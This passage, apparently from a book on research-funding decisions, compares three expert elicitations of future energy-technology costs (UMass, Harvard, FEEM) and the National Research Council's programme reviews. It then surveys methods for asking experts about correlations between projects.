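The committee acknowledged that it had not evaluated a portfolio. Each panel estimated the benefit of one programme, and the method includes no question about how likely two programmes are to succeed together. The panels therefore did not produce a joint distribution, which would give a probability for every combination of results across the programmes.

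This was a serious gap because several of the six programmes affected one another. Gasification turns coal into a gas before burning it, which makes the carbon dioxide easier to capture, and the sequestration programme relied heavily on gasification plants. It also relied on a new membrane for separating oxygen from air, which the department was funding through its gasification research, so a failure of the membrane would set back both programmes. The gasification panel decided it could not separate the benefits of the two programmes under a carbon tax, and the National Research Council published no estimate for gasification in that scenario.

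Suppose, for example, that two programmes are together worth $10 billion if both succeed and nothing otherwise. Each has a 50% chance of success with funding and 20% without, independently of the other. If the government already funds one, funding the second raises the expected benefit by $1.5 billion, from $1 billion to $2.5 billion. If it funds neither yet, funding one adds only $0.6 billion. Two panels that each assumed the other programme would be funded would report $1.5 billion apiece, or $3 billion in total, although funding both adds only $2.1 billion.

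Programmes can also reduce each other's value. The gasification panel thought that gasification plants could not compete if natural gas cost less than about $5 per million British thermal units, even if the research met all its goals. Another of the six programmes aimed to increase the supply of natural gas.

The panels could have asked about some of these links. The sequestration panel's members had already given probabilities for 2017 conditional on the results in 2012, and they could have answered similar questions about the membrane. Even the full set of links would not have shown how to divide a budget, because the panels compared the planned funding only with no funding. A programme that returns four dollars per dollar on average may gain nothing from an extra $10 million. The National Research Council warned against ranking programmes by their ratio of benefits to costs, and advised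 the department to re-estimate the trees with different budgets. Later researchers built models that allocate a budget across several technologies at once.

The committee recommended that the department evaluate all its applied energy programmes every three years. That would take about 40 panels, or 12 to 13 a year, for a research budget of about $2 billion. The department could run the reviews itself, hire a contractor or have the Council do them. For its own next phase, the committee proposed adding a renewable and a nuclear programme and working out how to evaluate a portfolio.

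The 2007 report predates any decision by the department on this proposal. It records that several of the department's offices supplied extensive data and analysis for the trial, but that the gasification panel found inconsistent goals in the staff's presentations and had to ask for clarification. The sequestration panel found that the programme's analysts were under pressure to show that its cost goals were achievable, and recommended that managers protect them from that pressure.

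## Three energy elicitation programmes and why they disagreed

The National Research Council's panels judged what a programme would achieve with its planned budget. Between about 2008 and 2011, three teams asked energy experts how the future cost of a technology would change if governments spent more or less on research. The teams were at the University of Massachusetts Amherst (UMass), Harvard and the Fondazione Eni Enrico Mattei (FEEM), a research institute in Italy. They completed 165 surveys with about 114 different experts on five technologies: nuclear power, solar panels, carbon capture at coal plants, biofuels and bioelectricity (electricity from plant matter).

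The teams had different funders and did not plan to combine their results. *Too early to pick winners* (Diaz Anadon, Baker and colleagues, 2014) later compared the results. Each team's results suggested that some technologies would benefit more from research money than others, but the teams disagreed about which ones.

### What each team asked

UMass was interested in radical breakthroughs, so it asked about 2050 and chose mostly academics. It named two to four values of a quantity, such as manufacturing cost, and asked for the probability of reaching each. Harvard and FEEM asked about 2030, and their experts gave the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles.

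| | UMass | Harvard | FEEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | American, mostly academics | American, from government, industry and universities | Mainly European, over half from government and non-profit bodies |
| Year of forecast | 2050 | 2030 | 2030 |
| Form of answer | Probability of reaching stated values | 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles | 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles |
| Solar questions | Panel cost, efficiency and lifetime | Separate costs of panels, inverters and other parts | Total cost of the electricity |
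| Usual method | Face to face, some by post | Post or online | Face to face, but nuclear online |
| Solar budgets ($ million a year) | 25, 140 | 205, 409, 4,091 | 171, 257, 342 |
| Carbon capture budgets ($ million a year) | 13, 48, 108 | 1,125, 2,250, 22,500 | No data |

The budgets differ so much because the teams set them in different ways. UMass based its budgets on how many laboratories could reasonably research a technology, which it worked out with some of its experts, and left out the cost of demonstration plants. Harvard included demonstration plants and asked each expert to recommend a national budget. The experts then forecast costs under that budget, half of it and ten times it. For most technologies, FEEM raised current European spending by 50% and by 100%. As a result, the highest UMass budget for carbon capture was less than a tenth of Harvard's lowest.

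All three teams warned their experts about overconfidence. The UMass interviewers asked experts for evidence against their own answers. Harvard's experts typically spent two to five hours on a survey. *Energy Technology Expert Elicitations for Policy* (Diaz Anadon, Bosetti and colleagues, 2014) describes how experts taking the postal version divided their recommended budget by placing 100 poker chips on a board showing research areas and stages of development. FEEM's interviews averaged more than three and a half hours. After giving percentiles, FEEM's experts also gave the probability that the cost would fall below a level the researchers chose, which exposed inconsistent answers.

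### Putting the answers on one scale

The answers had to be converted to the same quantity in the same year before they could be compared. Baker, Bosetti and colleagues explain the conversions in *Future Costs of Key Low-Carbon Energy Technologies*. For solar power they chose the levelised cost of electricity, which spreads the cost of a plant over all the electricity it produces. FEEM had asked for this directly, but the other two teams had asked about parts of the cost.

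A solar panel might cost $0.75 per watt of capacity. On the UMass assumptions, the rest of the system costs another $0.73 per watt, so a kilowatt of capacity costs $1,480. Spread over 20 years at 10% interest, this comes to about $174 a year. If the panels deliver 12% of their maximum output, each kilowatt of capacity produces 1,051 kilowatt-hours a year, so the electricity costs about $0.17 per kilowatt-hour.

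The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Harvard's experts expected the rest of the system to cost $1.67 per watt on average, which raises the cost of electricity from the same panel to $0.28. The 12% output figure came from FEEM, and most of the American experts assumed a higher output. At 20%, the cost would fall from $0.17 to $0.10.

Baker and colleagues also had to convert the UMass forecasts from 2050 to 2030. They assumed that the cost of each technology falls at a constant rate, which they based on past growth in production and past cost reductions. For solar power the rate was about 3% a year, so

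cost in 2030 = cost in 2050 × e^(0.0302 × 20) = 1.83 × cost in 2050.

The conversion therefore turned an expert's forecast of $0.10 for 2050 into one of $0.18 for 2030. For nuclear power, the assumed rate was only 0.22% a year, so the conversion raised cost forecasts by less than 5%.

This method uses the same rate for every research budget. If a bigger budget cuts the 2050 cost by 30%, the converted 2030 cost also falls by 30%, even though the expert was allowing the research 20 more years to produce results. This may be one reason the UMass results were generally more optimistic about the effect of research than those of the other teams.

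Baker and colleagues pooled the answers by weighting experts equally within each team and then weighting the teams equally. UMass had only three solar experts, while FEEM had 16 (Bosetti, Catenacci and colleagues, 2012, *The Future Prospect of PV and CSP Solar Technologies*). Each UMass solar expert therefore counted more than five times as much as each FEEM expert.

The pooled distributions often had several peaks, which Baker and colleagues smoothed into one. They thought the peaks usually came from experts whose ranges were too narrow, but acknowledged that peaks can also reflect different schools of thought. Some nuclear experts, for example, might expect factories to mass-produce small, cheap reactors, while others expect reactors to remain expensive. In that case, smoothing would move probability to costs in the middle that neither group expects.

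### Which technologies would benefit most

Diaz Anadon and colleagues measured the benefit of a larger budget by the percentage fall in a technology's cost. To calculate this, they assumed that outcomes at different budgets were perfectly correlated. They ranked the technologies by the largest median reduction from either budget increase, low to medium or medium to high.

| Rank | FEEM | Harvard | UMass | All three pooled |
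|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Solar | Carbon capture | Nuclear | Carbon capture |
| 2 | Biofuels | Bioelectricity | Carbon capture | Nuclear |
| 3 | Nuclear | Solar | Bioelectricity | Solar |
| 4 | Bioelectricity | Biofuels | Biofuels | Bioelectricity |
| 5 | | Nuclear | Solar | Biofuels |

Each of the five technologies came first or second for at least one team, and only carbon capture did so for two. If the teams had ranked the technologies at random, all five would have appeared in somebody's top two only 18% of the time. The rankings therefore agree no better than random rankings usually would.

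However, rankings can make small differences look important. The pooled median reduction was around 20% for most of the technologies, so a few percentage points could change the order. The rankings also ignore how much the reductions would cost. The high solar budget exceeded the medium one by $85 million a year in FEEM's survey and by $3.7 billion a year in Harvard's.

Some of the disagreement may reflect real differences between the United States and Europe. Biofuels came second for FEEM but fourth for both American teams. The US Department of Energy and the oil company BP were already investing heavily in biofuels, so American experts may have expected less from additional money.

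### How much of the uncertainty was disagreement

Experts within the same team disagreed too. Baker and colleagues split the variance of each pooled distribution into two parts:

σ² = Σ wᵢσᵢ² + Σ wᵢ(μᵢ − μ)².

Here wᵢ is the weight on expert i, μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of that expert's distribution, and μ is the pooled mean. The first sum measures the uncertainty each expert expressed, and the second measures the disagreement among experts.

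Suppose two equally weighted experts expect solar electricity to cost 10 and 20 cents, each with a standard deviation of 3 cents. Both means are 5 cents from the pooled mean of 15, so disagreement contributes 25 to the pooled variance. The experts' own uncertainty contributes 9, which makes disagreement 74% of the total. If each expert had a standard deviation of 6 cents, disagreement would make up only 41%, even though their means would be just as far apart.

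Diaz Anadon and colleagues report this share for FEEM and Harvard at each budget level. It ranges from 17.2% to 80.6%, both for solar power, and exceeds half in 21 of 27 cases. Among FEEM's solar experts, disagreement's share of the variance fell from 60% with the low budget to 40.4% with the medium one and 17.2% with the high one. Among Harvard's, it rose from 72.4% to about 80%.

European solar experts may have been closer to a consensus, but the questions also differed. FEEM asked for the total cost of electricity, so experts could look up published estimates and stay close to them. Harvard asked for the costs of separate parts, for which few estimates had been published. Each Harvard expert had also recommended their own budget, so two of them could have forecast different costs because they assumed different budgets.

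A large share of disagreement has two common explanations. Experts may be overconfident and give ranges that are too narrow, which contribute too little to the first sum. In that case, a funder should distrust the individual ranges and rely on the wider pooled one. Experts may also know different things that they have not yet shared, in which case bringing them together should help.

There is good evidence that the experts were overconfident. Many of their distributions hardly overlapped, including those of Harvard's solar experts. If ten experts are well calibrated, on average eight of their ranges from the 10th to the 90th percentile should contain the true cost, so those eight must all overlap. Well-calibrated experts who know different things can still have different best estimates, but fewer of their ranges would fail to overlap.

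A workshop on nuclear power gave some evidence on whether experts disagreed because they hadn't shared what they knew. Harvard and FEEM brought together 18 of the 60 experts from their online nuclear surveys for a day and a half. The experts discussed their disagreements and could then change their answers in private, but very few did. *Energy technology expert elicitations for policy* takes this as a sign that the experts had understood the online questions. It also suggests that sharing knowledge would not have removed much of the disagreement, which made up between 64% and 72% of the variance for nuclear power. But a day and a half may be too short to change the views of people who have worked on reactors for decades.

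The discussion did show that experts had different goals when they recommended research. Some were mainly concerned with climate change, while others also wanted to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons or produce hydrogen.

Disagreement between the teams added much less to the total variance, except for nuclear power. The teams' medians differed, but each team's pooled range usually included most of what the others expected. A funder who used only one team's results would therefore have had a fairly good idea of the range of possible costs, but could have been misled about which technology would gain most from research.

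### Does disagreement favour a broad portfolio?

Diaz Anadon and colleagues concluded that it was too early to favour particular technologies and that a broad portfolio might be best. They argued that no technology stood out, that experts expected diminishing returns from spending more on any one technology, and that funders should stay flexible while so much was unknown.

Disagreement among experts does not by itself justify a broad portfolio. Suppose a funder can divide a grant between technologies A and B, and each technology's benefit is proportional to the money it receives. If A gets the whole grant, one expert expects a benefit of $40 million and another expects nothing. If B gets it, both expect $15 million. A funder who trusts the experts equally and does not mind risk should give everything to A, for an expected benefit of $20 million. Splitting the grant equally would give only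 $17.5 million.

Diminishing returns do favour spreading the money. If half the grant would achieve most of what the whole grant could, funding two technologies is better than funding one. But this would be true even if the experts agreed completely.

Disagreement among experts is a reason to fund more projects at first if the funder can find out who is right before spending most of the money. Suppose half the experts believe in project A and half believe in project B, so each is equally likely to be worth $40 million or nothing, independently of the other. Choosing one now has an expected benefit of $20 million. If small grants to both would show which of them work, the funder has a 75% chance of finding at least one that does, and the expected benefit is $30 million minus the cost of the small grants. If everyone knew that each project was worth exactly $20 million, the small grants would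 be wasted.

The small grants are less useful if A and B depend on the same disputed assumption. The argument therefore supports making small grants to technologies that could fail for different reasons and then concentrating funding on those that do well, rather than dividing the whole budget evenly.

The pooled results also gave some reason to choose between technologies. Large funding increases for nuclear power and biofuels, from the medium to the high budget, did worse than every other option across the whole range of outcomes, but the teams did not fully agree on this, and the sums of money again differed.

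The payoff from a fall in cost also depends on how widely the technology is adopted. Carbon capture had the largest pooled cost reduction, about 40% when the budget rose from low to medium, but the National Research Council's panel thought that power companies would never adopt it unless the government limited emissions. A much smaller reduction in the cost of solar power could be worth more if many people buy solar panels. Diaz Anadon and colleagues acknowledge that a funder needs an economic model to account for adoption. Kanyako, Baker and Anthoff (2023), in *Identifying low-carbon energy R&D portfolios that are robust*, later combined the conflicting elicitations with models of climate damage to look for portfolios that perform well whichever experts are right.

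### Who the experts were

The choice of experts made a large difference to forecasts of nuclear power costs. *The future costs of nuclear power using multiple expert elicitations* (Díaz Anadón, Nemet and Verdolini, 2013) analysed 393 forecasts from 67 experts in the Harvard and FEEM surveys and a third by Carnegie Mellon University. Each forecast was an expert's median estimate of the cost of building a given type of reactor in 2030, excluding interest, under a given research budget. The forecasts averaged $4,872 per kilowatt of capacity and ranged from $506 to $14,156.

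They used a regression to estimate the effect of each characteristic while holding the others constant. They report the coefficients as percentage changes, which is accurate only for small effects because the model uses the logarithm of the cost. The table therefore also gives the exact percentages.

| Difference | Effect on forecast cost, as reported | Exact effect |
|---|---|---|
| Industry experts compared with academics | 32% higher | 37% higher |
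| Public-sector experts compared with academics | 14% higher | 15% higher |
| US experts compared with Europeans | 22% lower | 20% lower |
| Doubling public research spending | 8% lower | 6% lower |

The coefficient for research spending is -0.0843, so doubling the research budget lowers the forecast cost by about 6% (2^(-0.0843) = 0.943). At that rate, replacing academics with industry experts raises the forecast cost as much as cutting the research budget to a fortieth of its size.

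Motivational bias does not easily explain why industry experts gave the highest cost forecasts, since people who sell reactors have reason to make them look cheap. The nuclear study suggests that people in industry think more about labour, materials and licensing. It also notes that Europe had built nuclear plants more recently than the United States and that those projects had gone over budget. Industry and European experts may therefore have been better informed, but the regression can't show whose forecasts were more accurate.

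These differences affect the forecast cost more directly than they affect the benefit of research. If an industry expert expects a reactor to cost $6,000 per kilowatt and an academic expects $4,500, both may still think that doubling the research budget would cut the cost by 6%. But a portfolio model also has to predict whether anyone will build the reactor, and the two forecasts could lead to opposite predictions.

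For solar power, by contrast, Verdolini, Diaz Anadon and colleagues (2015) found in *The Effects of Expert Selection, Elicitation Design, and R&D Assumptions* that neither employer nor nationality affected the experts' central estimates. One possible reason is that companies had recently installed many solar panels, so academics and industry experts had seen similar evidence about costs. An analyst therefore can't use a correction that works for nuclear experts on solar experts.

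The Harvard and FEEM teams also checked whether experts recommended more money for their own specialities. The experts rated their knowledge of each branch of a technology, such as a particular type of reactor, and the teams compared these ratings with the experts' recommended budgets. They found little evidence that experts favoured the branches they knew best. But each survey covered only one broad area of technology, so the comparison could not detect whether nuclear engineers, for example, exaggerated the benefits of nuclear research as a whole.

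### Interviews and confidence

*Energy technology expert elicitations for policy* roughly estimates that surveying 11 experts online costs at least 40% less than interviewing them. It also concludes that online and postal surveys can replace interviews without introducing bias, partly because few experts changed their answers at the nuclear workshop. But even experts who understand a question perfectly can give too narrow a range.

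In *Quantifying the effects of expert selection and elicitation design on experts' confidence*, Nemet, Diaz Anadon and Verdolini (2016) measured how wide experts' ranges were. They combined 16 elicitations, with 169 experts, on the same five technologies. For each forecast, they divided the distance between the 10th and 90th percentiles by the median. An expert with a median of 10 cents and percentiles of 7 and 15 cents would score 0.8.

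Ranges from face-to-face interviews were 33% wider than those from postal or online surveys, after allowing for technology, budget, employer and region. The interviews widened the ranges mainly by lowering the 10th percentile, the expert's best case, and had a less consistent effect on the worst case. The interviewers may have prompted experts to think of technical possibilities they would otherwise have missed. Diaz Anadon, Liu and colleagues found that interviews in the solar data were also associated with lower central estimates (*The impact of expert selection, elicitation design and R&D assumptions*, an early draft of the solar study).

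Nemet and colleagues consider this result particularly robust, but they also offer a rival explanation, that experts who agree to a long interview may already be more open-minded about the future. Teams usually used one method for everyone in a survey, so the comparison depends on a few teams' choices rather than on 169 separate ones. Harvard mostly used post and online surveys, while FEEM and UMass did most of the interviews. These teams also asked different questions, and the regression did not fully control for that. Randomly assigning experts to an interview or a survey would settle the matter.

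The nuclear results show that such comparisons can be fragile. In the 2013 study, experts who answered in person gave narrower ranges than those who answered online, although only 3% of the forecasts came from interviews. In the later study, nuclear experts gave wider ranges in person. The later data included 12 nuclear forecasts from UMass, where researchers had calculated the percentiles from experts' probabilities for stated goals. This different form of question may have contributed to the wider ranges. For all the technologies together, Nemet and colleagues report similar results without the UMass data.

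Employer and region had smaller effects on confidence. Academics gave ranges about 12% wider than industry experts, mainly because of the nuclear surveys. Europeans gave ranges about 12% narrower than Americans, mainly because of biofuels, but in some versions of the solar study's analysis Europeans gave wider ranges. Nemet and colleagues advise against choosing more academics or Americans just to reduce overconfidence, and recommend a mixture of backgrounds.

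### Larger budgets and uncertainty

Nemet and colleagues found that, on average, experts were no more certain about a technology when it received more research money. Larger budgets were associated with wider ranges of estimates for solar power and narrower ranges for biofuels. Verdolini and colleagues found that extra money for solar power improved experts' best-case estimates more than their worst-case estimates.

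The budget's effect on experts' confidence also differed between teams. In FEEM's interviews, larger budgets were associated with wider ranges. In Harvard's surveys, the same expert tended to give a narrower range with a larger budget. Perhaps people feel more confident about a research programme they have designed themselves, as Harvard's experts had.

Nemet and colleagues conclude that experts expect research to make technologies cheaper but not to clarify which ones are most promising. The surveys do not really support the second part, because they recorded how uncertain the experts were at the time about costs in 2030. An expert could have been very uncertain about what a large solar programme would achieve and still have expected its first five years to settle the question. For a funder who can change course, a wide range of possible results is a reason to try a technology, as long as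 the early results are informative.

### Why experts may ignore the size of the budget

In all three programmes, experts expected larger budgets to lead to lower costs, but they may not have paid much attention to the actual amounts. Baker and colleagues suspect that an expert might give much the same answer for an increase from $20 million to $40 million as for one from $200 million to $400 million. They therefore compared low, medium and high budgets instead of exact sums.

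Carbon capture gives the clearest sign of a problem. UMass experts expected research to cut the extra cost of building a plant with carbon capture by $800 per kilowatt, while Harvard's experts expected a cut of about $200. Yet UMass's high budget was only $95 million a year more than its low one, and Harvard's was over $21 billion a year more. The UMass experts therefore expected about 900 times as large a cost reduction per extra dollar of research funding. Some of this gap must come from their focus on breakthroughs, the longer time allowed and the cost of Harvard's demonstration plants, but these differences probably don't explain all of it.

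Such questions are difficult even for experts. A scientist may know what it costs to run a laboratory for a year, but not what a country could achieve by spending $4 billion a year on solar research. The highest nuclear budget that any expert considered was $80 billion a year, far beyond anyone's experience. Experts also have to separate the effect of one government's research budget from other influences on costs, such as research by companies and other countries, and subsidies for buyers, which can lower costs by increasing production.

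The form of the questions may make this worse. An expert asked about half the recommended budget, then all of it, then ten times as much can easily respond to the words "half" and "ten times" instead of the dollar amounts. Anchoring may also keep the later answers close to the first. In the nuclear study, the recommended budget lowered costs by about 15% compared with lower budgets, and ten times that budget lowered them by about 25%.

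These figures may instead reflect a sound judgment that the extra money would achieve little. Baker and colleagues found that in every case but one, the improvement per dollar fell as budgets grew. The best ideas may get funded first, or researchers may only be able to do so much by 2030, whatever their budget.

But experts who ignored the amounts would produce the same pattern. Suppose an expert lowers their cost estimate by 6% whenever the budget doubles. Raising the budget from $20 million to $40 million a year then lowers the estimate by 6%, and so does raising it from $200 million to $400 million, an increase ten times as large. An analyst would conclude that the expert believes in steeply diminishing returns, even if the expert had never thought about them. This matters because diminishing returns were one of the main arguments for a broad portfolio.

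A team could test for this by giving similar groups of experts different amounts of money under the same labels. If a "medium" budget of $50 million and one of $500 million produced the same forecasts, the experts would probably be responding to the label. It might also help to describe a budget in terms experts know from their own work, such as the number of laboratories it would support, as UMass did when it set its budgets. Baker and colleagues suggest asking what researchers could achieve with more time as well as with more money. If experts expect much more from ten extra years than from a doubled budget, they probably think the work is slow, rather than that good ideas are running out.

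## How experts can be asked about correlations

The three energy teams mostly asked about one technology at a time, which gives no information about whether technologies tend to improve together. Harvard's vehicle survey was an exception. Several kinds of car depend on better batteries, so the researchers wanted to know how the cars' future costs were related. After the experts estimated each technology's cost in 2030, the researchers told them to assume a given cost for one technology and re-estimate another's. An expert who lowers the estimate for plug-in hybrids after assuming that electric cars have become cheap must think the two costs are positively correlated, and the size of the change shows how strongly.

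Chan and Diaz Anadon (2016), in *Improving Decision Making for Public R&D Investment in Energy*, used Harvard's results in a portfolio model. They report that the team left these questions out of its other surveys because they were mentally taxing and the surveys were already tiring. The model covered 25 technologies, which make 300 pairs. It already needed at least 300 numbers for the costs of individual technologies, so asking about every pair would have doubled the work. The experts also worked in separate fields. Advances in grid batteries could also help electric cars, for example, but storage and vehicle experts answered different surveys.

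The research team therefore proposed the correlations itself, using a Delphi process, in which people revise their estimates over several rounds after seeing the group's answers. It assumed that many pairs were independent, but a correlation of zero is also an estimate and can be as wrong as any other. The team knew the technologies well, but nobody had tested how well its members judged correlations.

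Diaz Anadon and colleagues had a similar problem when they compared a technology's cost at different funding levels. The experts had given a separate distribution for each budget but had not said how the results would be related, so the researchers tried both perfect correlation and independence. Suppose an expert expects solar electricity to cost 10 cents with a small budget and 8 cents with a large one, and both distributions are normal with a standard deviation of 2 cents. With perfect correlation, the larger budget always saves exactly 2 cents. With independence, the expected saving is still 2 cents, but there is a 24% chance that the larger budget leads to a higher cost. Independence is hard to believe, since a physical obstacle that holds solar panels back with a small budget would probably still be there with a large one.

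### Five ways to ask

The table shows how an expert would answer each question to express a correlation of 0.5 between two projects, A and B, that each have a 30% chance of success. The percentile question applies to quantities such as costs, rather than to success or failure.

| Format | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Direct correlation | What is the correlation between A and B? | 0.5 |
| Conditional probability | If A succeeds, what is the chance that B succeeds? | 65% |
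| Joint probability | What is the chance that both succeed? | 19.5% |
| Conditional percentile | If A's cost is at its 70th percentile, at what percentile do you expect B's cost? | 60th |
| Common cause | What do both projects depend on, how likely is it, and what are their chances with and without it? | An assumption with a 46% chance of being true; 65% each if it is true, zero if not |

To convert the conditional probability, multiply it by A's chance of success. Both projects succeed with probability 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.195, so the correlation is

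(0.195 − 0.3²) / (0.3 × 0.7) = 0.5.

Experts can check a direct estimate of a correlation against the conditional chances it implies. Suppose projects A and B each have a 30% chance of success. When two projects have the same success probability, their correlation equals B's chance if A succeeds minus B's chance if A fails. An expert who gives a correlation of 0.5 should therefore agree that A's success would raise B's chance from 30% to 65%, and that A's failure would halve it to 15%, since B's overall chance must still be 30%.

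Small errors change the correlation more in some question formats than in others. Overstating the conditional probability by 5 percentage points raises the correlation by 0.07, while the same error in the joint probability raises it by 0.24, because the joint probability can only vary between zero and 30%.

Werner, Bedford and colleagues (2017), in *Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling*, review these formats and several others. One is a seven-point verbal scale, from a very strong negative relationship to a very strong positive one, which the analyst converts into a correlation. Another is the probability of concordance. Clemen and Reilly (1999), in *Correlations and Copulas for Decision and Risk Analysis*, give the example of choosing two men at random and asking for the chance that the lighter one is also the shorter one. This question is natural for a large population,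 but if there is only one population of an endangered tree frog, an expert on how temperature affects its size has to imagine two separate populations with different temperatures. Most research projects are also one of a kind, so they present the same difficulty.

### Answers that cannot all be true

An expert can give a correlation that is impossible. Suppose A has a 10% chance of success and B has a 50% chance. They can't both succeed more than 10% of the time, so their correlation is at most

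(0.10 − 0.10 × 0.50) / √(0.10 × 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.50) = 0.05 / 0.15 = 1/3.

This is the correlation if A never succeeds without B. An expert who believes that might well call the relationship very strong and answer 0.9.

An expert may give correlations that are each possible but cannot all be true together. Suppose an expert gives a correlation of 0.9 for projects A and B, 0.9 for B and C, and zero for A and C. If each project has a 50% chance of success, a correlation of 0.9 means that two projects have different results only 5% of the time. Whenever A and C differ, one of them must also differ from B, so A and C can differ at most 10% of the time, and their correlation must be at least 0.8. For quantities such as costs, the limit is less strict, but the correlation between A and C must still be at least 0.62.

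Mathematicians call a set of correlations positive definite if it passes a slightly stricter version of this test. When an expert answers one pair at a time, it is harder for the answers to pass as the number of projects grows. The analyst can adjust the answers afterwards, but then the expert may no longer agree with them. The analyst can also tell the expert in advance which values are still possible, but Werner and colleagues note that this makes the questions less intuitive.

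### Joining costs together

Ordinary correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, so it can change if the analyst replaces a cost with its logarithm, even though the expert's beliefs have not changed. Rank correlation avoids this by comparing the order of values instead of their sizes. It is 1 if a higher cost for A always goes with a higher cost for B, whatever the shape of the relationship. Chan and Diaz Anadon chose rank correlation because they thought experts would find it more natural.

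The conditional percentile question uses rank correlation. If A's cost is at percentile a, written as a fraction, and the rank correlation is ρ, the expected percentile of B's cost is

0.5 + ρ(a − 0.5).

If a is 0.7 and ρ is 0.5, this gives 0.6, the 60th percentile. The answer must lie between the 30th and 70th percentiles, because ρ must be between -1 and 1. An expert who says the 80th has forgotten that extreme values of one quantity usually occur with less extreme values of the other.

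A portfolio model also needs to combine the separate cost distributions. A copula is a function that joins separate distributions into one, and Clemen and Reilly recommend the copula of the normal distribution. In a simulation, the computer draws a pair of correlated numbers from a normal distribution, converts each number into a percentile, and looks up that percentile in the expert's distribution for A or B. Repeating this thousands of times produces pairs of costs that have the expert's distributions and the right rank correlation.

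This greatly reduces the number of questions. Fully describing ten projects that can each succeed or fail takes 1,023 probabilities, whereas the success probabilities and pairwise correlations come to only 55 numbers. But the choice of copula determines everything the expert did not specify. Two copulas with the same rank correlation can differ in how often both costs are extremely high together. Under the normal copula, extreme values are close to independent, and Werner and colleagues cite its wide use in finance before the 2008 crash as an example of poor practice. Research funders have the same reason for concern if one false assumption could make a whole group of projects fail.

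### Which format works best

Clemen and Reilly tested three formats on 58 business students in 1997. The students judged the correlations between the monthly returns of three pairs of shares or share indices, and the researchers compared their answers with 20 years of data.

| Pair (true correlation) | Direct correlation | Concordance | Conditional percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 and Dow Jones (0.95) | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
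| Chrysler and a car industry index (0.74) | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Chrysler and the drug maker Eli Lilly (0.17) | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Average error | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

The format made almost no difference to accuracy, although the students found the direct question easiest. Their average error of 0.24 was only slightly better than the 0.26 they would have had by answering 0.74 for all three pairs.

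The students did much better as a group. Their direct answers averaged 0.81, 0.62 and 0.25, which puts the pairs in the right order with an average error of 0.11. Winkler and Clemen (2004), in *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods*, found more generally that averaging over more experts improves correlation estimates much more than asking the same expert in several formats.

The direct question did better in a larger comparison. *Assessing dependence* (Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, 2000) compared six formats in two experiments. Asking directly for the correlation was the most accurate and easiest format, and it did not lead to mathematically impossible answers. According to Werner and colleagues, the participants were business students with some statistical training, who judged pairs such as height and weight or two share prices. Joint probabilities were the least accurate and often implied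 impossible correlations, as one might expect, since converting them to correlations strongly magnifies errors. Conditional probabilities ranked fourth for accuracy and were among the worst for consistency.

Many analysts still ask for conditional probabilities. Werner and colleagues found 53 case studies in which analysts elicited dependence, and about 61% of the models used were Bayesian networks, diagrams in which arrows show which events influence which. These models often take conditional probabilities as inputs, so asking experts for them directly avoids a conversion.

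The Harvard vehicle questions have some experimental support too. Werner and colleagues describe a comparison by Revie, Bedford and Walls of five ways to ask people how two quantities vary together, using examples such as male and female life expectancy. The most accurate method was to give people the value of one quantity and ask them for percentiles of the other, much as the Harvard researchers had done. It also produced no contradictory answers. Tiredness may therefore have been a bigger problem with the Harvard questions than their form.

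Morales-Nápoles, Hanea and Worm (2014), in *Experimental results about the assessments of conditional rank correlations by experts*, tested people with more statistical training. Nine graduate students and five researchers judged how sulphur dioxide from power stations in and around Alabama was related to fine particles in the air. One version of the problem used correlations from real data. In the other, Morales-Nápoles and colleagues had changed the correlations and made one negative. Each person answered one version by giving conditional probabilities, and the other by giving one rank correlation directly and then the ratios of the remaining correlations to it.

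The direct format had an average error of 0.23 on the real data, compared with 0.43 to 0.49 for conditional probabilities on the real data and for both formats on the altered data. So the direct format helped only when the relationships made physical sense, perhaps because people could draw on what they knew about pollution. Neither format did significantly better when each person's whole set of correlations was compared with the true set. Errors also tended to grow as the questions added conditions. The longest questions asked about particle levels when emissions from five groups of power stations were all above their medians.

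Someone who is good at judging single quantities may be poor at judging correlations. In one of the two groups, the participant who scored by far the best on single quantities was among the worst on correlations in both versions. Under a common scoring method, the result would have depended entirely on that person's answers. Werner and colleagues report that in a later study of rainfall, too, the best judges of single quantities were not the best judges of dependence.

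Morales-Nápoles and colleagues suggest giving more weight to experts who estimate known correlations well. In their best case, this raised the group's score from 0.66 to 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. But they chose the weights and measured the improvement on the same correlations, so the gain would probably be smaller on new ones.

All these experiments used quantities whose correlations the researchers could calculate. Most people have seen many tall and short adults, but nobody has seen the same pair of research projects run repeatedly, so the error for research projects could easily be larger than 0.25.

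### How much an error of 0.25 matters

Clemen and Reilly also examined how such errors affect a decision, using an invented airline considering buying an aircraft. Its profit depends on the price level, hours flown, the share of seats filled and operating costs. They raised or lowered the correlations, except for two they had set to zero, by 0.25 in every possible combination. Five of the 81 combinations were mathematically impossible. In half of the others, the expected profit stayed within 7% of the original figure and the standard deviation within 13%.

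An error of this size can change which projects a funder chooses. In the example with three vaccine projects, where only the first success pays, the funder should replace B with C if the correlation between A and B exceeds 0.25. If the correlation is 0.4 but an expert estimates 0.15, the funder will keep B. This reduces the expected payoff by only $0.36 million, from $5.8 million to $5.44 million, because A and B together are worth almost the same as A and C when the correlation is near 0.25. Treating a correlation of 0.67 as zero costs more, $1 million. Rough estimates of the strong correlations may therefore be worth more than precise estimates of all of them.

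### Inverses, stories and counting

People often confuse a conditional probability with its inverse. Suppose again that projects A and B have success probabilities of 10% and 50%, and that B succeeds 90% of the time when A does. Both then succeed 9% of the time, so A succeeds 18% of the time when B does. If the interviewer asks for A's chance of success given that B succeeds and the expert says 90%, the interviewer can point out that this implies a 45% chance of both succeeding, which is impossible because A has only a 10% chance of success.

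The opposite mistake is harder to notice because the answers are still consistent. If the interviewer asks for B's chance of success given A's success, and the expert instead gives A's chance given B's success, 18%, the correlation comes out at -0.21 instead of 0.27. The model would then treat B as insurance against A's failure, when B is actually more likely to fail if A does. Projects with equal success probabilities avoid this problem, because the two conditional probabilities are the same.

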